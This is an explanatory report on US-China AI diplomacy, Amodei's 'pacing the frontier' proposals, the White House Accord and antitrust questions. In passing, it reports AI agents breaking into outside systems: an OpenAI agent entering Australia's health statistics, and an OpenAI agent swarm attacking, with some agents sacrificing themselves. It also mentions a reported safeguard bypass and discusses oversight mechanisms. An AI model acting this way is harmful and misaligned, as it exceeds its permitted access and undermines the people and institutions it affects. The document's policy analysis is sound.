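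US and Chinese officials discussed AI in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. Expectations were low. The consultant Paul Triolo thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the eighth round of trade consultations.

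Trade officials meet often and have the authority to make deals, which the Geneva delegations lacked. But the arrangement ties AI safety to tariffs. The current trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027, and if it collapses, the AI talks could stop too.

Before the summit, Trump had called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, while Chinese leaders and state media had dismissed Amodei's warnings as scaremongering to help America win, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Even so, on September 24 Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

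The two governments published nearly identical sentences about this, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and China called it "AI". Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the leaders also agreed to use the new term. China's own statements show little sign of that agreement. Xinhua's Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting used "super intelligence" only when reporting what Trump had said.

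The two countries' different terms will matter if the American legal definition of super intelligence, which Trump ordered in September, turns out to be narrower than what China means by AI. An American official might then decide that an accident with an ordinary chatbot didn't require a warning, while a Chinese official expected one.

The governments disagreed more openly about what the dialogue could lead to. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Kratsios repeated his warning against global governance. Two days after the announcement, a Chinese spokesman said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). So China wants the talks to support wider rules, but the United States agreed to the talks on the understanding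 that they wouldn't support such rules.

### How would the incident channel work?

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, raised some of the same questions when the White House announced the deal in September, and neither government had published answers nearly eight weeks later.

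At the September talks, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Those alerts could leave out an AI system that ran up huge bills or corrupted a hospital's records. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

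China's negotiators seem to have thought harder about the channel itself. A person involved in the Chinese side of the talks described their aims to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. They wanted to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, and then settle:

- which incidents a government must report;
- how quickly it must report them;
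- what information it must share;
- what happens if it fails to do so.

These are the right questions. But the source is anonymous and the outlet is close to the state, so the list may be meant partly to make China look serious. The post also calls for more countries to have a say in discussions of AI, which Washington is likely to resist.

The two sides had left these details for a further exchange in November, but it isn't clear that it took place. Yonhap thought the White House might have meant the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, which lasted an hour and would have left little time for reporting deadlines. But the Associated Press reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) that the two countries had scheduled a separate dialogue on AI. Xinhua's summary of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention one. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the caption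 to an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne quotes two versions of the agreement from that interview, one that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

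These are very different promises. If an armed drone were choosing which of three trucks to hit, the first version would require a person to take part in that choice, while the second might require only that an officer had ordered the operation that morning. The second, looser version would require little of either army, since commanders already decide when to launch major operations. The Pentagon probably prefers it, because it refused to accept Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

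China's summary of the meeting doesn't confirm either version. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's dangers and keep it under human control. He had said much the same in his speech in Shanghai in July, so his remarks may not reflect a new agreement. They don't contradict Bessent either, and Beijing may still confirm his account later, as it did in May after he announced the plan for a dialogue.

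By comparison, the Lima statement is narrower but more solid, because both governments put it in writing. More than a week after Shenzhen, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work. Inspectors would also have trouble checking it, because a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step.

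In the same interview, Bessent said that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between that and the agreement. The two can be compatible, because armies can compete over the quality of their weapons while both requiring a person to approve an attack. But the side that feared it was losing would be tempted to drop the requirement, since waiting for approval slows a weapon down.

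Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of December 5, neither government had published an AI agenda for the meeting. Tariff cuts and the expiring truce will probably take up much of the meeting. The consultant George Chen, quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks progress is easier on farm trade than on AI or chips. The best opportunity for AI may be the "action plan" for stable relations that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up. It could include rules for the incident channel without a separate treaty.

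### Unofficial talks

Scholars, scientists and former officials from the two countries have also been meeting privately, in what diplomats call *Track Two* dialogue. The participants can't commit their governments, so they can discuss concessions that an official couldn't mention without seeming to offer them. The series between Brookings and Tsinghua continued through the 28 months without official talks, so when those talks resumed, both countries still had people who knew the subject and each other.

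Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua's Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed a list of red lines for AI systems. The list would, for example, bar systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval and from helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Neither government has adopted it.

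It's hard to trace any official agreement to these meetings. Scholars had been discussing AI and nuclear command for years before the Lima statement, but American officials had adopted the same rule in 2022 and didn't need scholars to suggest it. The meetings are slightly more likely to have influenced the incident channel. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue* considers a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommends narrower steps, including exchanges on how to test models and a way to communicate about incidents. The September deal and Bessent's November agenda contain both steps, but Bessent himself pressed for the channel, and it's an obvious idea.

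The same scholar suggests that the two countries hold joint or parallel exercises. This may be the most useful proposal for the channel, because officials would have to decide whom to call, what to tell them and how soon, and would discover the gaps before a real emergency.

### What could the channel prevent?

An incident channel is most useful when one country might mistake an accident for an attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's health statistics during what OpenAI described as an internal training and evaluation exercise. As an American ally, Australia had no reason to suspect an attack. If the agent had got into a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officers might well have suspected one.

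A message from Washington would help only if Beijing believed it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is an 80% chance the intrusion was deliberate. They expect the United States to report a real accident 90% of the time, but also to claim that a deliberate attack was an accident 60% of the time. After a message calling the intrusion an accident, they should still put the chance that it was deliberate at 73% (0.8 × 0.6 ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9)). If the message had to include technical records that are hard to fake, so that an attacker could send a convincing one only 10% of the time, that chance would fall to 31%. The information the two sides agree to share therefore matters more than the speed of the line. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks they could start with technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details, according to EconoTimes, though he warns that distrust could get in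 the way.

The two governments could also use the channel to warn each other about third parties. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy worries that AI could help small groups misuse biology. Neither government would gain by hiding a plot to do this from the other, so they may find it easier to share these warnings than to admit problems with their own models.

Many people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up that teleprinter link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which the United States took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American planes heading towards the area were going to help the ship,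 not to join the war.

A less famous 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is the closer parallel, because it dealt with the questions that the AI statements leave open.

| | US–Soviet hotline and accidents agreement | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Signed agreements | Separate statements after a summit |
| Staff | Teams on duty around the clock | Not announced |
| What triggers an alert | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war | Not defined |
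| What follows | The weapon's owner must try to make it harmless or destroy it | Not defined |

The second of those agreements came eight years after the first, so the gaps in a channel announced in September 2026 aren't surprising in themselves. But AI is developing faster than nuclear weapons did, and an AI incident is much harder to define than the possible explosion of a nuclear weapon. An AI agent that breaks into a computer system may be malfunctioning, following a criminal's orders or doing what a careless employee asked, and its developer may not know which for days.

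Staffing matters because a warning can reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In 1995, Norwegian scientists told Russia that they planned to launch a research rocket, but nobody told the radar crews, who thought it might be an American missile. President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. AI adds an extra step because a private company will usually be the first to know about an incident. If OpenAI or DeepSeek doesn't notice or report one, its government has nothing to pass on.

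A government may also choose not to answer a call. The United States and China already have hotlines, including one between their defence ministries. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing refused the Pentagon's request for a call with China's defence minister. China had cut off several military contacts the previous August to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, which might help. But Beijing has tended to treat contact as a reward for good relations, so it could refuse calls when relations are at their worst.

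Embarrassment can also keep governments from reporting accidents. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Within five months, the disaster had led to an international convention on reporting nuclear accidents. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory might leave no trace that other countries could detect, so they could depend entirely on the government responsible to tell them. A prompt warning might give the other side time to disconnect its most important networks, though it wouldn't stop the system.

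## Can coordination begin among companies and democracies and then reach China?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to slow it down. Some people who want limits would therefore start with the companies and governments that are easiest to persuade, and bring in China later. The best-known plan of this kind is Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026. It proposes that companies keep improving their models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up, which he calls *pacing*. The plan draws on both democratic leadership and global coordination. American companies could slow down because they were ahead, and export controls would preserve their lead while Washington looked for a deal with Beijing.

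### Why Amodei changed his mind

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of the day couldn't act on their own or deceive people in any serious way, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can do both, so he thinks researchers could learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

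He came to think developers needed this time soon because of recursive self-improvement and the attack by OpenAI's swarm of agents, some of which sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents, and he wants every developer to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

Many employees of frontier AI companies had already reached a similar conclusion. In July, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. Amodei's company had also argued that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. He therefore wants the rest of the industry, and eventually China, to slow down too.

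### The three steps

The first step is to let *embedded evaluators* from outside groups such as METR work inside each company. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists the terms Anthropic offered. Evaluators get desks, badges and company laptops, and can examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. The company may remove confidential details, but the evaluators may tell the public if they mattered. Anthropic committed to this step alone and has since begun working with evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

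This step comes first because a company that promises to slow down needs a way to convince its competitors that it has. In the second step, governments and companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei prefers "checkpoints" based on what a model can do. For example, a model that could break out of closed test environments would need certified safety properties before release. Nearly all the frontier developers in democracies are American, so this second step depends mostly on the US government.

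The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei considers four possible agreements with Beijing, according to Parekh:

| Agreement | Amodei's view of its chances |
|---|---|
| A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Feasible |
| Testing before release, through a global standards body | Hard to enforce |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Just on the edge of possible |
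| A full pause | Unlikely any time soon |

He compares the speed limit to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, but satellites can't show whether a Chinese laboratory is using its newest model to design the next one. Embedded evaluators could find out, but Beijing would have to let them in, and it would probably want to send its own people to OpenAI and Anthropic.

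Meanwhile, the United States would not sell China advanced chips or chip-making machines, and would act against smuggling, remote access, distillation and the theft of model weights. Amodei thinks these measures matter most over the next three to five years.

### How to spend a lead

Amodei says that pacing among democracies is "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian states. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If they stopped work completely, China would catch up in seven months. If they worked at half their normal pace, they would lose half a month of their lead every month, so the lead would last 14 months. In that time they would make seven months of normal progress, so they would again gain seven months for safety work, as they would at any other reduced pace.

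This is less than the year or two that Amodei wants. To get that much time, the United States would need either an agreement with China or the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks tighter controls could produce. But time spent on safety would shrink that lead, and Anthropic's paper on 2028 treats a lead of a few months as almost worthless for security. If the United States insisted on staying 12 months ahead, even a 24-month lead would leave only 12 months to spend on safety.

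Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. That can be true only if China slows down too, or if export controls widen the lead as fast as American companies lose it by slowing down.

The calculation also assumes that China improves at a steady pace and that everyone knows how far behind it is. The results change if either assumption is wrong:

| If the US halves its pace and… | The lead lasts | Extra time for safety |
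|---|---|---|
| China is seven months behind and keeps its pace | 14 months | 7 months |
| China is really only four months behind | 8 months | 4 months |
| China was already gaining one month on the US every four months | 9.3 months | 4.7 months |
| Half of China's progress comes from copying American models, so China slows down too | 28 months | 14 months |

Not knowing the size of the lead over China is a serious problem, because Epoch AI's estimates of it since 2023 range from four to 14 months. A careful government would plan to use only the four months it could be fairly sure of.

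The last row of the table is awkward for Amodei. If China depends heavily on American models, it will slow down when American companies do. A crackdown on distillation should widen the American lead, but it would also make China's progress less dependent on American models. In this example, a crackdown that ended all copying would have to double the lead, from seven months to 14, to provide the same extra time.

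Domestic rivals make the margin smaller still. If OpenAI were one month behind Anthropic, Anthropic could delay for only one month before OpenAI overtook it, however far behind China was. Anthropic therefore can't use America's full lead over China to slow down unless its domestic rivals slow down too. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI responded to Amodei's September essay by publicly agreeing that the industry should slow down, but agreeing in principle is much easier than delaying a valuable product.

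In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that any realistic lead would be enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without falling behind.

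Lifland's plan would test China's intentions sooner than Amodei's would, but it would use up the American lead during the talks. The first SALT agreements took two and a half years to negotiate. A full American pause of that length would put China well ahead unless China paused too.

### Five principles and a short delay

On November 30, Amodei turned the second step into an outline for American legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles:

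1. **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company gives outside assessors access like that of its employees.
4. **A speed limit:** companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. An agency could make them wait longer.
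5. **Pacing the frontier:** the government can stop models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which federal law would set minimum standards and states could go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed federal law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

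The speed limit is the most unusual of the five. Amodei accepts that AI already helps developers with coding and other routine work, but he wants to prevent a cycle in which each model builds its successor without people understanding what it has done. The limit would be hard to apply because somebody has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last one. A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

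Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. The AI Futures Project estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the later training run can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime.

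Waiting periods would do more, because they would apply to every new generation of models. The next table gives the median delays that Lifland reports. The last column is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay before superintelligence |
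|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A 60-day wait would therefore provide about a third of the shortest delay that Amodei hopes for. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, and Gould and Bostock point out that this model would be only slightly worse. The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown, so its members have some reason to stress how little these measures achieve. But they credit Anthropic for the 14-day wait, which they consider useful practice for longer ones.

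Häggström (2026) criticises Anthropic's offer more bluntly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and the offer to slowing down to 85. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the offer, which suggests that investors didn't consider it a great sacrifice either.

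### The White House Accord

Two months earlier, the Trump administration had chosen a gentler approach. On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. They committed to four layers of control over frontier models:

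1. The company monitors what its models can do during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and oversees the response.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The third commitment resembles Amodei's first step, though an auditor with less access than an employee could satisfy it. None of the commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models.

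There are no penalties for breaking the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

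That same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, a company can fail to act on problems its own staff find. The accord's fourth layer is meant to prevent this, but company directors also have a duty to shareholders, and nobody outside the company can punish them for ignoring an auditor.

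### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American competition law also makes Amodei's second step difficult. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges are especially strict with competitors who agree to produce less. Any company may slow down by itself, but if several agree to do it together, their customers may get a worse product for the same price.

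Four paying AI subscribers made this complaint in a lawsuit six days after Amodei published his September essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they want to represent subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs say the companies made a deal when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The companies can answer that agreeing with an essay isn't a contract, and courts require more than similar behaviour to prove a conspiracy. That defence would weaken if the companies started setting specific limits together.

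A good motive may not protect AI companies from competition law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competition law doesn't allow people to defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement on safety grounds.

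Amodei expected this problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. Senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad one. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", a way to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call the request "a ruse".

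Their suspicion is reasonable, since the leading companies could save a lot of money if they all trained fewer models. Expensive standards for everyone would also protect these companies by holding back smaller competitors, but a limit on only the most capable models would help those competitors catch up.

Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing ways to test models is probably fairly safe legally, but agreeing on when to train the next model is not. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its assurance wouldn't stop customers from suing. Lawyers haven't settled the question, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks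 contributors whether a joint slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

The simplest solution is for Congress to set the limits itself, since companies that obey a law don't have to make a deal with each other. They may also lobby for such a law together. This makes the legislation Amodei proposed in November a better route than the waiver he suggested in September. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Parekh 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), but Trump could veto a bill. Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's latest proposals got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

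### Do chip controls help or prevent a deal?

Amodei wants to keep the controls throughout all three steps because they protect the lead that American companies would use to work on safety. In November he backed three bills to strengthen them, including the MATCH Act on chip-making tools. But keeping the controls whatever happens leaves the United States with little to offer China. If American companies were going to slow down as much as their lead allowed anyway, Beijing could wait and catch up without promising anything.

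Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten to throttle China's AI development unless both sides slow down. The threat gives the United States leverage only if China can avoid the throttling by cooperating. Under Amodei's plan, China would face the chip controls whether or not it cooperated.

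Relaxing the controls would also be risky, because the United States couldn't take back the chips if China broke the agreement. It could instead let Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries, and cut them off if they cheated. Washington could do this through the licences it introduced for foreign data centres in November 2026. But Beijing wants to be self-reliant in chips and computing power, so it might not value access that Washington could withdraw.

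The controls haven't prevented all cooperation. China agreed to the AI incident channel while they were in force, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen days after Washington tightened them. But neither country gave up much in those talks, so they are weak evidence about whether China would accept a limit on its best models.

Amodei's language may also make a deal harder. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, criticises him for saying that Chinese projects would run safety risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Shultz considers this untrue of the American companies and unproven of the Chinese ones. He has a point about the American companies, because Amodei's essay is largely a response to an American company's failure to control its AI. The comparison with China is less clear, because Chinese developers have also made safety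 promises but outsiders know little about how well they keep them.

### A first step or a rival bloc?

A small group of countries can write rules that later cover the whole world. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, in 1987. Members restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 they agreed to create a fund to help poorer members pay for substitutes. China joined the next year, and eventually every UN member did.

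During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a committee called CoCom, which kept advanced technology from communist states. It never led to cooperation with the Soviet Union. CoCom closed in 1994, and Russia joined its successor only after the Soviet state had collapsed.

The coalition that Amodei proposed in June 2026 would combine both kinds of club, and The Decoder compared its logic to that of the Cold War. Joining would require China to give up AI-powered repression, which it is unlikely to do, but it could still adopt the members' safety rules. Democracies that want those rules to reach China will probably have to let it adopt them without joining the rest of the coalition.

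The comparison with the ozone treaty has limits. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, but a country that gave up superintelligence would have no substitute for it. A fund would also do little to persuade China, which can pay for its own AI.

Supporters of starting with democracies can still argue that rules at home make American promises more believable. Washington can hardly ask Beijing to let evaluators into DeepSeek if OpenAI can legally keep them out. Domestic rules would also show which methods work before negotiators put them in a treaty. But governments might stop there. Companies and officials who benefit from the lead over China may decide that one more year ahead is worth more than an agreement, and a coalition with no date for approaching China could postpone talks indefinitely.

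### Should companies set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks Amodei is right about the dangers of commercial competition but wrong about who should restrain it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it proposed to slow down, and that Amodei didn't delay selling shares to the public despite his worries. A slowdown that affected every company equally would tend to keep Anthropic ahead.

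Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the officials who supervise banks from inside, but banks have to admit those officials and face large fines if they break the rules. Karpf thinks Anthropic's evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators with the same skills earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic and might hesitate to embarrass a future employer.

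The right to publish their findings gives the evaluators some protection, but Anthropic can still decide whom to admit and for how long. A law could fix much of this by making access compulsory, paying evaluators from a fee on all developers, and barring evaluators for several years from joining the companies they assess. Amodei's November proposals include compulsory access.

Amodei and Karpf are now closer than Karpf's September criticism suggests. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants governments to hold companies liable when their products hack websites, and to enforce the rules strictly enough that the companies slow down. Amodei has since called for regulation as well as liability, though the two still disagree about how much to rely on each. Liability works best for harm that a company can pay for afterward, so it would do little about a catastrophe that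 bankrupted the company or killed the people who might have sued.

A broader objection is that Anthropic is taking part in the race it warns about. Häggström describes the company as competing, mainly with OpenAI, to reach self-improving AI and superintelligence. He thinks slowing down isn't enough and developers need to stop.

Amodei argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. This probably spreads some good practices, and OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits the pattern. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can encourage better practices without being first. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies that Anthropic is therefore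 running two races at once, and that even its best safety practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

Other critics think regulation itself would benefit Anthropic. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that a ten-person start-up couldn't afford to comply with the complex rules Amodei favours. Congress could avoid most of this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which very small companies can rarely afford to train.

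Letting the government decide is also risky. In June 2026, days after Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks. Parekh says officials acted on a report of a method of bypassing the models' safeguards that outside experts thought applied to every frontier model. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military AI. Amodei still wants the government to have this power, but with a clear procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed decisions while the science of measuring AI risk is so poor, but he would rather trust the government than the companies.
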